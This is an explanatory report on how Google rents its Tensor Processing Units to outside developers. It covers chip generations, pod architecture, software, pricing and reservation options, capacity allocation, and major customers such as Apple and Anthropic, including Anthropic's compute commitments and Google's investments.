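# Google Cloud TPU: how Google sells its AI chips to outside developers

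## What a customer rents and how the parts work together

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Google built the first ones more than a decade ago for its own services, including voice recognition and translation, as Vahdat recounts in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026). In 2018 it began renting them to outside developers through Google Cloud, its cloud-computing business. A customer rents TPUs along with the computers they plug into, the links between them and the software that runs on this hardware.

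Most AI developers elsewhere use graphics processing units (GPUs), chiefly Nvidia's. GPUs were first designed for drawing images, but their parallel design also suits other work that repeats an operation over large blocks of data. Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* contrasts this history with the TPU's narrower purpose. At the core of a TPU is a matrix-multiply unit, a grid of simple arithmetic cells that engineers call a systolic array. The grid measures 256 by 256 in Ironwood, the newest generation on general offer. Numbers enter at the edge, and each cell multiplies, adds the product to a running sum and passes its data to the next. The chip therefore fetches a number from memory once and uses it many times. Other units on the chip handle general computation, and "SparseCores" handle the lookups into huge tables that recommendation systems need. TPUs are slow at irregular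 work, such as sorting.

### The generations on offer

The launch dates below come from Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes* when listed there. The last column comes from Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, as of November 14, 2026, except for chips before Trillium, where it comes from the April version of that page.

| Generation | Date | Main purpose | Can customers use it? |
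|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2018 | First Cloud TPU | No longer listed |
| v3 | January 2019 | Larger models, with twice v2's memory | No longer listed |
| v4 | By August 2023 | Large-scale training | No longer listed |
| v5e | By August 2023 | Cheaper training and serving | Yes |
| v5p | By December 2024 | Training large models | Yes |
| Trillium (v6e) | December 2024 | Training and serving | Yes |
| Ironwood (TPU7x) | Preview November 2025, general release March 2026 | Large-scale training and serving | Yes |
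| 8t | Announced April 2026 | Large-scale training | "Coming soon" |
| 8i | Announced April 2026 | Serving and reinforcement learning | "Coming soon" |
| 8tx | Announced November 2026 | Confidential serving | "Coming soon" |
| 8i Max | Announced November 2026 | Very long inputs, larger models | "Coming soon" |

Announcement dates are a poor guide to when an ordinary developer can start using a chip. Google presented Ironwood in April 2025. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2025) announced its general availability on November 6 in *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs*, but the release notes record only a preview on November 24 and general availability on March 31, 2026, almost a year after the April presentation. The eighth generation is labeled "coming soon." Some large customers may have early access to it, but for everyone else Ironwood is the current chip.

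Google split the eighth generation into the 8t for training models and the 8i for serving them to users, because the two jobs make different demands on a chip. The 8i has three times the on-chip memory of the 8t (384 megabytes against 128), so it can keep more of a model's working record of a conversation next to the arithmetic units. The 8i Max doubles the 8i's compute and puts two chips on one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. The 8tx is for governments and regulated companies. Encryption normally protects data in storage and in transit, but the data has to be decrypted for processing. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) explains that the 8tx protects data during processing too, with a secure enclave in the hardware. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) judges the 8tx and 8i Max better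 suited to private data centers than to the cloud.

The main specifications, all of them Google's figures, are these:

| Chip | Chips per pod | Memory per chip | Memory speed | Peak compute per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5p | 8,960 | 95 GB | 2,765 GB/s | 459 teraflops (16-bit) |
| Trillium | 256 | 32 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 918 teraflops (16-bit) |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 192 GB | 7,380 GB/s | 2,307 teraflops (16-bit), 4,614 (8-bit) |
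| 8t | 9,600 | 216 GB | 6,528 GB/s | 12,600 teraflops (4-bit) |
| 8i | 1,152 | 288 GB | 8,601 GB/s | 10,100 teraflops (4-bit) |

A teraflop is a trillion operations per second, and the number of bits is the precision of each number. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second but makes the arithmetic coarser, so the figures in the last column are not directly comparable because they mix precisions. Google advertises nearly three times Ironwood's compute per pod for the 8t, but the table gives that ratio only when 4-bit operations on the 8t are compared with 8-bit operations on Ironwood. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, say that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the matrix unit's throughput, so the gain per pod at equal precision is probably closer to 1.4 times. The 8t's memory is also slower than Ironwood's, which matters less in training than in serving.

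### From one chip to a pod

An Ironwood chip consists of two dies, each with 96 GB of memory, and Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* explains that a program treats them as two separate devices. Four chips attach to one host computer. The host runs a TPU VM, a virtual machine with 224 virtual processors and 960 GB of ordinary memory. This VM is the smallest unit of Ironwood that a customer can rent.

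Sixteen hosts make a cube of 64 chips, arranged four by four by four, that fills one rack. Each chip links to six neighbors, two along each axis. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, report that links inside the cube run over circuit boards and copper cable, while links leaving its faces run over optical fiber. Each of the six faces has 16 chips with one outward link each, so 96 fibers leave the cube.

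Those fibers end at optical circuit switches. Each switch bounces a beam of light from an input port to an output port, and the pairing holds until Google's software changes it. This saves time and power compared with an ordinary network switch, which turns light into electrical signals, works out where each packet should go, and turns the signals back into light. A full Ironwood pod needs 48 optical circuit switches, 16 for each of the three axes, with one for each position on a cube's face. Every switch has 144 inputs and 144 outputs, a pair for each cube.

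The switches let Google build a slice, the group of linked chips that a customer rents, from cubes that may be far apart in the building. For a 64-chip slice, the switches connect each face of a single cube to the opposite face, while for 128 chips they join the faces of two cubes. The resulting grid, in which every row closes into a ring, is called a 3D torus. If a cube breaks, Google can route around it and use another.

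Slices smaller than a cube come in sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32 chips, and Google's list of common shapes runs up to 2,048. A whole pod is 144 cubes:

- 144 × 64 chips = 9,216 chips
- 9,216 × 192 GB = 1,769,472 GB, or about 1.77 petabytes of memory
- 9,216 × 4,614 teraflops = about 42.5 exaflops at 8-bit precision

Each die holds its own portion of the 1.77 petabytes of memory, so the software has to divide the model among the dies. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces major computing boost with Ironwood chip, new hypercomputer upgrades* (2025) repeats Google's claim that a pod is 24 times as powerful as the supercomputer El Capitan, but the standard ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit arithmetic, so the pod's 42.5 exaflops are not directly comparable with El Capitan's score. Few customers would want all 9,216 chips as one slice, because the more cubes a slice needs, the more often one of them is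 out of order. Patel and colleagues expect the largest size to see little use.

Outside the pod, data travels over the ordinary data-center network, which is far slower than the direct links between chips. Each Ironwood chip has 100 gigabits per second of bandwidth on the network, compared with 9,600 gigabits per second over the direct links, counting both directions. Programs that span several slices are therefore designed to exchange as little data as possible between them.

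The 8i replaces the torus with a layout Google calls Boardfly, which has four chips to a board, eight boards to a group and 36 groups to a pod, with direct links between groups. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away, because data can travel either way around each ring. That distance matters little in ordinary training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors, but it slows "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the model that may be on any chip. Boardfly cuts the longest path to seven hops, and Gupta and Mugazambi report up to 50% lower latency for communication-heavy work.

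### One job, from request to result

Suppose a team wants to train a model on 256 Ironwood chips. It packages its program and everything the program depends on into a container, then submits the container to Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed service for running containers across many machines. In the request, the team specifies a machine type, a slice shape and a source of capacity, such as a reservation. The shape here is 4 by 8 by 8, which means four cubes and 64 TPU VMs. Google supplies this kind of slice only as a whole, because a training run can't start with a machine missing.

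Once the optical switches have joined the four cubes and the VMs are running, GKE starts a copy of the program on each VM. The XLA compiler translates the program into TPU instructions, including the exchanges of data between chips. Each VM reads its share of the training data from storage and feeds it to its four chips. The chips compute, combine their results over the direct links, update the model and begin the next step. The program periodically saves a checkpoint to storage, so that a failure loses minutes or hours of work instead of the whole run. When training ends, the trained model is in the customer's storage, and the team deletes the machines to stop the charges.

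Early customers worked on their own virtual machine and connected over the network to the TPU, then called a TPU node. They could not log in to the computer that held the chips. In June 2021 Google introduced the TPU VM, which lets users log in to that computer with full administrator rights. Developers could now debug a model line by line there, use local disks and run their own data-preparation code.

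GKE support followed in August 2023. GKE places a job on suitable machines, adds or removes machines, and repairs or replaces those that fail. In Autopilot mode, which Google Cloud recommends, it also configures the machines. GKE can also join several slices for a single job, a feature called Multislice.

For its first months, Ironwood was available only through GKE. On June 1, 2026, Compute Engine, Google's basic service for virtual machines, added support for TPUs, so customers who want direct control of individual machines can now rent Ironwood without Kubernetes. Google Cloud's *TPU resources in Compute Engine* states that new generations, starting with Ironwood, work only through Compute Engine or GKE, and that the older Cloud TPU interface gets only fixes. By that rule, the eighth generation will also be available through both, although Ironwood was still the newest chip on Compute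 Engine's list of supported TPUs in August 2026. GKE is still required for Multislice and All Capacity mode.

All Capacity mode, provided through TPU Cluster Director, is for customers with large reservations. Google normally holds back some of a customer's reserved chips as spares and swaps them in when something fails. In All Capacity mode, the customer gets every chip, sees the health and position of each host, and can place a job on a chosen cube or schedule maintenance for it. The customer also becomes responsible for handling failures, according to Google Cloud's *Deploy TPUs in All Capacity mode in GKE*. Google tries to repair broken machines in place and advises customers to keep spare capacity. Customers running long jobs therefore can't use all the extra chips for those jobs, but they can run less urgent work on the spares and free them when needed. Google Cloud's *All Capacity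 mode overview* lists Trillium and Ironwood as eligible, while the GKE guide covers only Ironwood.

### What "AI Hypercomputer" means

Google sells all this under the name AI Hypercomputer, which covers a range of products rather than a single machine. In April 2026 Google Cloud included in that range the 8t and 8i, servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, virtual machines on Google's own Axion processors and on Intel and AMD ones, a data-center network called Virgo, a high-speed file system (Managed Lustre), PyTorch support for TPUs and new features of GKE.

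A customer orders one of those parts: a TPU slice, a GPU machine, a GKE cluster or a file system. The label has also become looser. Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer release notes* record that in August 2026 Google widened the documentation to every GPU series it rents, including machines with the V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017. Google offers TPUs and Nvidia GPUs in the same cloud, with the same GKE and storage, so a company can train on one and serve on the other without changing supplier, though it does have to change software.

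### The software, and the work of leaving CUDA

Code for Nvidia chips depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and the many libraries built around it, none of which run on a TPU. The native way to program a TPU is with JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing, and XLA, which compiles a whole program into instructions for the chip and merges operations to reduce memory traffic. Google also publishes MaxText, a ready-made example of large-model training in JAX, and Tunix, a library for refining models after training.

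Most developers outside Google write in PyTorch, and TPUs long had a poor reputation for running it. On a GPU, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as it reaches it, which makes mistakes easy to find. PyTorch/XLA, the older software for running PyTorch on TPUs, recorded operations and compiled them later. It also lacked PyTorch's standard tools for spreading a model over many chips, so customers had to rewrite that part of their code with special TPU functions.

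The work of moving a model from GPUs to TPUs depends mainly on how far a team has strayed from standard operations. A plain model may need few changes. Teams must rewrite custom kernels, the hand-tuned routines that speed up work on a GPU, in Pallas, Google's Python-based language for writing kernels. Sometimes the method itself has to change. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, stores a model's record of a conversation in scattered blocks of memory and looks up their addresses as it goes, which TPUs do badly. The TPU version fetches the next blocks while the chip is still processing the current ones. For mixture-of-experts models, the usual GPU method sorts pieces of text by the expert that will process them. Google's developers wrote a routine that avoids the sorting, and a Google engineer reported a three- to fourfold speedup.

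vLLM presents its current TPU backend as running PyTorch models without further code changes. Patel and colleagues doubted this in November 2025, given how few models it then supported. Coverage has widened since, at least in the rival program SGLang: by July 2026 LMSYS (2026) listed DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Grok and several other model families as working on recent TPUs, through JAX.

Patel and colleagues complained more broadly that Google's own engineers have excellent tools for TPUs that outsiders never see, so a new customer gets weaker performance at first. They thought this was a problem only for "small and/or lazy users", which is a little harsh, since most companies that might rent a few dozen chips have no compiler specialists. They also criticized Google for keeping key code closed. XLA in general was open source, but the part that targets TPUs was not, and neither was the runtime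 that operates the chips or the code for training across several pods. When a program failed or ran slowly, even expert users could not inspect this code to find out why.

Google has since dealt with much of the PyTorch problem. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) announced a replacement for PyTorch/XLA on April 7, and a preview was open by April 22. TorchTPU runs operations immediately, as on a GPU, and works with PyTorch's standard tools for distributing a model. daily.dev's summary of the announcement, also titled *TorchTPU*, mentions a mode that merges operations as the program runs and increases speed by 50 to 100% or more. In May PyTorch still described TorchTPU as not yet public. By mid-November Google's product page called it open source and linked to its documentation.

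Customers can also train across pods with Pathways, the system Google built for its own large runs, which became generally available on GKE on November 9, 2026. It lets one Python program direct many slices. After a failure, it can continue with fewer slices and add the lost ones back later without a restart. The list of supported chips runs from v5e to Ironwood and includes no eighth-generation chip so far.

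The complaint about closed code has weakened less. Google distributes Pathways as prebuilt container images that run on top of libtpu, the TPU runtime library, and TorchTPU passes its compiled programs to XLA. The November product page lists JAX, TorchTPU, XLA, MaxText, Tunix and vLLM as open source, but not the runtime.

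## Prices, reservations and who gets capacity

Google prices TPUs by the chip-hour, meaning one chip rented for one hour. The price depends on how long the customer agrees to pay and on whether Google commits to having chips available. On-demand rental has the highest list price, even though Google does not guarantee that a chip will be available.

### The ways to buy

The terms in this table come mainly from Google Cloud's *Plan your Cloud TPU resources*, as of August 2026. DWS is the Dynamic Workload Scheduler, Google's system for short-term capacity.

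| Way to buy | Customer promises | Google promises | Longest run | If chips are short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | To pay for hours used | Not to take the chips back | No limit | The request fails |
| Spot | To pay for hours used and accept interruption | Only a short warning | No limit, but Google can stop it at any time | The request fails, or a running job stops |
| DWS Flex-start | To pay for hours used | An uninterrupted run once it starts | 7 days | The request waits |
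| DWS Calendar mode | To pay for the whole booking, used or not | Chips on fixed dates | 90 days | No dates are open |
| Reservation of a year or more, with a commitment | To pay for the whole term, used or not | Exclusive use of the chips | The whole term | The start date moves back |

Spot customers rent chips that nobody else is using. Google gives 30 seconds' warning before taking them back (Google Cloud, *About accelerator consumption options for AI/ML workloads in GKE*). A job can't count on saving a large model in that time, so it has to save checkpoints as it runs. To use a stopped machine again, the customer must delete and recreate it (Google Cloud, *Request TPU Spot VMs*). Google suggests Spot even for pre-training, the longest stage of building a model, provided the job can tolerate interruptions.

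With Flex-start, the customer requests a number of chips for a set duration, and the request stays open until Google can fill it, according to Google Cloud's *Request TPU Flex-start VMs*. Google sets aside a separate pool of chips for these requests, so they are more likely to be filled than on-demand ones, but customers can't predict when their jobs will start. A job that needs more than seven days has to save its state, stop and rejoin the queue.

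Calendar mode removes the wait. The customer first looks up when the desired chips are free in a region, then requests those dates. Google answers within a minute and places the chips close together to shorten the network path between them, according to Google Cloud's *Choose a reservation type*. The choice of places is narrow, though. In August 2026 customers could book Ironwood this way in a single zone in Iowa, v5p in one zone in Ohio, and Trillium in one zone each in Ohio and Tokyo. (A zone is a separate part of a cloud region.)

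On Google Cloud, a commitment is a promise to pay for one or three years in return for a lower price, while a reservation holds particular chips for the customer. Google combines the two for TPU reservations of a year or more. It also offers an "on-demand reservation," which starts as soon as chips are available. The customer pays for these chips even when not using them.

### List prices

Prices are in US dollars per chip-hour. The on-demand and commitment prices for Trillium, v5p and v5e date from 2025. Google Cloud listed the lowest price for each chip late that year, and topshot.pages.dev's *Tpu/pricing*, an unofficial copy of Google's table, adds the regions. The DWS prices for those chips come from Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*, as of September 2026. Google had scheduled new DWS prices for November, so these may already be out of date. The Ironwood prices are secondhand,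 from *Negotiating Google Cloud When GPU and TPU Capacity Is the Scarce Good*, which Redress Compliance, a consultancy for cloud buyers, wrote after July 22, 2026.

| Chip | Region | On-demand | Flex-start | Calendar | One-year | Three-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood (secondhand) | Iowa | $12.00 | $6.00 | $8.40 | $8.40 | $5.40 |
| Ironwood (secondhand) | London | $13.20 | not given | not given | $9.24 | $5.94 |
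| Trillium | Ohio, South Carolina | $2.70 | $1.35 | $1.89 | $1.89 | $1.22 |
| Trillium | Netherlands | $2.97 | $1.35 | $1.89 | $2.08 | $1.34 |
| Trillium | Tokyo | $3.24 | $1.35 | $1.89 | $2.27 | $1.46 |
| v5p | Ohio, South Carolina | $4.20 | $2.10 | $2.94 | $2.94 | $1.89 |
| v5e | Iowa, Ohio, Oregon, Nevada | $1.20 | $0.60 | $0.84 | $0.84 | $0.54 |

Redress Compliance attributes its Ironwood figures to Google's published rate card, but Spheron's *google tpu v7 ironwood vs nvidia b200 inference cost*, a cloud vendor's blog post online in July 2026, says Google had published no Ironwood rate. Google's own documents don't resolve the disagreement. Google Cloud's *SKU Groups*, a catalogue of billable items, has included on-demand Ironwood since November 2025 but shows no prices, and the September list of DWS prices omits Ironwood.

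The figures fit Google's usual pricing. Discounted prices are the same percentages of the on-demand price as for older chips (50% for Flex-start, 70% for one year, 45% for three), and London costs 10% more than Iowa, just as the Netherlands costs 10% more than Ohio for Trillium. Google may have added Ironwood to its price list after Spheron checked it. But Redress Compliance makes at least one mistake with Google's lists, reporting no Flex-start price for an eight-GPU Nvidia machine when Google lists one of $38.32 an hour. The $12.00 is probably a real list price, but a buyer should get a quote from Google before budgeting on it.

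If the Ironwood price is right, Trillium is cheaper for raw compute. At on-demand prices, an hour of peak 16-bit compute costs about $2.90 per petaflop (a thousand teraflops) on Trillium, $5.20 on Ironwood and $9.15 on v5p. Ironwood's advantages over Trillium are six times the memory per chip and much larger slices.

DWS prices are the same in every region. In Tokyo, this makes Trillium cheaper in Calendar mode, at $1.89 an hour, than with a longer, one-year commitment, at $2.27. But DWS and Spot prices change more often than the others. As of September 2026, Google Cloud could change Spot prices daily, Flex-start prices weekly and Calendar prices monthly. Flex-start and Calendar customers pay whatever price is in effect while their machines run.

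### A worked example and the break-even rule

Suppose a team needs a 256-chip Trillium slice, which is a whole Trillium pod, for 30 days in Ohio:

- 256 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 184,320 chip-hours
- On-demand: 184,320 × $2.70 = $497,664
- Calendar mode: 184,320 × $1.89 = $348,365
- Flex-start: 184,320 × $1.35 = $248,832

Flex-start costs half as much as on-demand, but 30 days of work takes at least five runs, with a wait before each. Calendar mode costs 30% less than on-demand and fixes the dates, so on-demand makes sense for a job like this only if the calendar is full or the team can't tell when the job will finish. At the three-year rate the month would cost $224,870, but the team would owe about $8.2 million over the full term.

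Whether a commitment pays depends on how much of the time the chips are in use. Let *c* be the committed price, *p* the on-demand price, *H* the hours in the term and *u* the share of those hours that the customer actually uses. The commitment costs *c* × *H* regardless of use. Buying the same hours on demand costs *p* × *u* × *H*. The commitment is therefore cheaper when *u* is greater than *c* / *p*:

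- One year: $1.89 / $2.70 = 70%, or about 256 days out of 365
- Three years: $1.22 / $2.70 = 45%, or about 495 days out of 1,095

A team that ran its chips nonstop for the first 17 months of a three-year term and then stopped using them would still pay slightly less in total than at on-demand prices.

Comparing commitments with on-demand makes them look better, though, because on-demand is the most expensive alternative. Measured against Flex-start, the one-year threshold is $1.89 / $1.35 = 140%, which no customer can reach, and the three-year threshold is 90%. For work that can wait in a queue and fits into seven-day runs, a one-year commitment never saves money, so the reason to sign one is to be sure of having the chips.

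The rule also depends on stable prices. If the on-demand price of Trillium fell by a fifth to $2.16, the one-year threshold would rise from 70% to 87.5%. A newer chip can also make the committed one a poor buy. Redress Compliance advises customers to ask for the right to move a commitment to newer generations, and to sign for a shorter term if Google refuses.

### What the chip price leaves out

The chip price appears to include the host computer. In Google's own example, four v4 chips at $3.22 each and the virtual machine they belong to came to $12.88 an hour, exactly four times the chip price. The billing console shows machine-hours, so a four-chip Ironwood machine at the secondhand price would appear as $48 an hour. Other costs come on top:

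- Storage for training data, checkpoints and any extra disks.
- Data transfer, especially when the data sits in another region or has to leave Google's network. On May 1, 2026, Google Cloud raised its list prices for sending data out over three kinds of direct network connection in North America, Europe and Asia.
- Idle time. Charges run whenever the TPU is ready for use, including while a team loads data, hunts for a bug or restarts after a failure.
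- Taxes.

Idle time is the easiest of these to underestimate. If 15% of the rented hours are idle, a chip rented at $2.70 an hour costs $3.18 per useful hour. With a reservation, idle time includes every night and weekend when no job is running.

### Quotas

Before renting any TPU, a customer needs quota, which is a cap on how many chips a project may use. A project is a group of a customer's Google Cloud resources. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* states that a request can fail for lack of hardware even when the project has quota left. Each TPU generation has its own quota in each region, with separate allowances for standard and Spot use. Reservations count against the standard quota.

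The older Cloud TPU interface counts processor cores per zone instead. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU quotas*, as of February 2026, lists default on-demand quotas of 512 cores for Trillium and 128 for v5p. Trillium has one core per chip and v5p has two, so those quotas allow 512 Trillium chips and 64 v5p chips. The default Trillium quota lets a project request two of the 256-chip slices in the example above, which together cost almost $1 million a month on demand, but doesn't guarantee that it will receive either. Google automatically approves small quota increases for some chips, but the threshold for Trillium was zero in every zone, so any increase needed a review.

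In *TPUv3 capacity in europe-west4*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user described trying for about a week to create a 32-core slice of old v3 chips in the Netherlands. Each attempt failed with a message that the zone had no more capacity. The user could create an eight-core v3 machine there, so the shortage was of larger slices. One thread about an old chip can't show how common such failures are. But *Streamline TPU provisioning with Custom Compute Class*, a post on the same forum, refers to "highly constrained TPU availability" and recommends setting up a GKE cluster to accept on-demand, Flex-start or Spot machines, whichever is available.

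### Who comes first

On Alphabet's July 22, 2026 earnings call, Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of the Google parent company, described a "supply-constrained environment" that had lasted several quarters. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said baseline capacity goes first to frontier AGI development, meaning Google's own most advanced models. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Both statements come from Redress Compliance's account of the call, which paraphrases Pichai.

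Redress Compliance concludes that outside customers without a written allocation get capacity after both Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and Google Search. The DeepMind claim follows from Pichai's statement, but the consultancy inferred the claim about Search. It does not report Pichai ranking outside customers against one another.

The purchase terms largely determine that ranking. Customers with reservations have exclusive use of their chips until the term ends. Flex-start customers draw on a separate pool, on-demand customers compete for whatever is free, and Spot customers keep their chips only until someone else wants them. Pichai's priority therefore probably matters most when Google divides up new chips, before outside customers can reserve them. Many of those customers have already signed contracts. Google Cloud's backlog, the revenue under contract that it has yet to earn, stood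 at $514 billion, and Google expected more than half of it to become revenue within two years. That figure covers all of Google Cloud, so it doesn't show how many TPUs are already committed. To cover its capacity shortfall, Google also rents data-center capacity from other companies, an approach Ashkenazi called a "bridging strategy."

A buyer with a long contract can still be left waiting if Google has promised only "commercially reasonable efforts" to deliver. Redress Compliance advises large customers to stop haggling over the discount, which they can read off the price list, and negotiate for a named chip, a minimum number of chips each quarter, a named zone, a delivery date and compensation for delays. It suggests committing to only 50 to 60% of expected demand until Google has signed the delivery schedule. It also warns that an offer of faster delivery in another region can hide a price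 rise, since moving a Trillium order from Ohio to Tokyo adds 20%. The firm sells this kind of advice and offers only its own experience as evidence that Google accepts such terms, but its reasoning is sound, because a discount is worth little if the chips arrive a year late.

Small buyers have much less bargaining power than large ones. In December 2025, Google Cloud told customers who wanted Ironwood to go through their Google account team. By August 2026, anyone with quota could request it on demand, queue for it or look for open dates in Iowa. For a team that needs a few dozen chips, Calendar mode comes closest to the guarantee a large customer gets, and the team pays the one-year price without committing to a year. If no dates are open, the team can queue with Flex-start, try an older chip or another region, or run on Spot and save its work often.

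## The customers, from early research users to Anthropic and Meta

Some of the earliest outside users of TPUs used them for free. In 2017 Google set aside 1,000 Cloud TPUs for researchers, under a program now called TPU Research Cloud. Google lends chips to successful applicants for a limited time and expects them to publish their results or code. The researchers still pay for storage and other cloud services.

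EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to build open alternatives to OpenAI's GPT-3, got free chips from Google this way. Two of its members, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, released a model called GPT-J in June 2021. It has six billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. They trained it on about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took roughly five weeks on 128 v3 chips. Wang also published the training code, written in JAX, which gave other TPU users a working example to copy. But EleutherAI did not become a lasting customer, and it trained its next large model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on Nvidia GPUs from the cloud company CoreWeave.

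### The startups, Apple and Safe Superintelligence

AI startups then became paying customers. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, signed a multi-year agreement with Google Cloud in November 2021 and trained models on v4 chips. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, chose Google Cloud in February 2023. In March, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said the company had trained the fourth version of its image generator on v4 chips but ran it for users on GPUs. Character.AI, a chatbot company, announced in May that it would use TPUs.

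Cohere, Anthropic and Character.AI each had founders who had worked at Google. That experience probably helped the companies adopt TPUs, which were then hard to use for anyone who had learned on Nvidia chips. Announcements of TPU customers rarely include the number of chips, so it is difficult to tell a large customer from a small one.

Apple gave more detail in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), which describes training a server model on 8,192 v4 chips, in eight slices of 1,024 connected over the data-center network, and a smaller model for phones on 2,048 v5p chips. Apple's training software was built on JAX. The paper is better evidence than a press release because Apple published it to explain its models and had no TPUs to sell. It also shows that a company with its own chip designers would rent Google's chips for a job of this size.

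Safe Superintelligence, a research company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, became a customer in April 2025. It has no product and uses TPUs for research. Alphabet reportedly also invested in the company that month. Google was already both a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it, and that arrangement soon grew much larger.

### Anthropic's million chips

In November 2023 Google said that Anthropic would serve Claude on v5e chips. In October 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs, to train Claude models as well as serve them. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) valued the deal at "tens of billions of dollars", and the company expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026, or more than a kilowatt per chip, including its share of the host computers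 and cooling.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would get 400,000 of the chips through Broadcom, the company that helps Google design TPUs and has them made, and rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for $42 billion. Their estimate gives a rough idea of what the largest TPU customer pays:

- $42 billion / 600,000 chips = $70,000 per chip
- Over three years: $70,000 / 26,280 hours = $2.66 per chip-hour
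- Over five years: $70,000 / 43,800 hours = $1.60 per chip-hour

The contract lengths here are assumptions. At three years, Anthropic would pay $2.66, about half the $5.40 list price reported secondhand for Ironwood on a three-year commitment, and less than a quarter of the on-demand price. The true rent would be higher if the chips arrive gradually during the term, because Anthropic would get fewer hours for the same money, and lower if the $42 billion also buys storage and other services. A large discount is plausible either way, but the $2.66 estimate is too uncertain for another buyer to quote in a negotiation.

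In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Google Cloud (2026) said some of the capacity would come through Google Cloud and some as Google-built TPUs supplied through Broadcom. The investor site inter.capital puts Broadcom's part at about 3.5 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031.

### What Anthropic owes

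Anthropic had to disclose much more when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a US company files before such a sale, appeared on October 26. A week later, the company filed an amended version that listed its minimum commitment to Google as $121.3 billion, up from $114.5 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

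In the table, the terms of the amended filing come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and those of the original come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
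| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and others, for more TPU capacity | Estimated $125 to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not given |

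The first three amounts are minimums, which Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage." If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, with some exceptions. The SpaceXAI figure is a ceiling, so adding up the whole column would overstate what Anthropic has to pay. Anthropic left the additional TPU capacity out of its table of obligations because the price depends on how much arrives and how it is deployed. An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years, but Zinner could not establish whether that covered the same agreements.

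Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google averages about $16.5 billion a year over the contract. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so it can afford the payments at its current size. But its revenue is less certain than these payments. About 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

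Short contracts are also expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year ones. It gave this as one of the two main reasons for an operating loss of $567 million.

### The money that flows back

Google invests in Anthropic as well as selling to it. Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. The additional money depended on revenue targets and on conditions in Anthropic's compute contracts with third parties. In April, Fortune (2026) reported a larger pledge of up to $40 billion.

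The agreement also gave Google an option to buy shares alongside the public offering, with up to $10 billion of any purchase counting against the remaining financing. Google used the option in November. Anthropic (2026) lists Google and Broadcom among seven companies that together bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the offering price of $83. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google bought about $10 billion of these shares, leaving $10 billion of the conditional financing. Anthropic got that money sooner and without the conditions, but the total Google had promised did not grow.

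After the offering, Google held 13.4% of Anthropic, worth about $147 billion at the offering price. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) estimates that Google had invested about $23 billion beforehand, bringing the total to about $33 billion. That is more than a quarter of the minimum Anthropic owes Google for cloud services. In effect, part of the TPU revenue in Google's order book is Google's own money being returned, although Anthropic also has plenty of cash from customers and other investors.

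Broadcom, by contrast, provides financing by deferring rent rather than lending cash. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a fee each quarter. Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, Anthropic can cover these fees with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. (This sum is unrelated to the $42 billion that Patel and colleagues estimated for rented chips.) Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom adds interest to the debt every quarter, at 9% a year normally and 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period." At 9%, $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would become a debt of about $1.56 billion.

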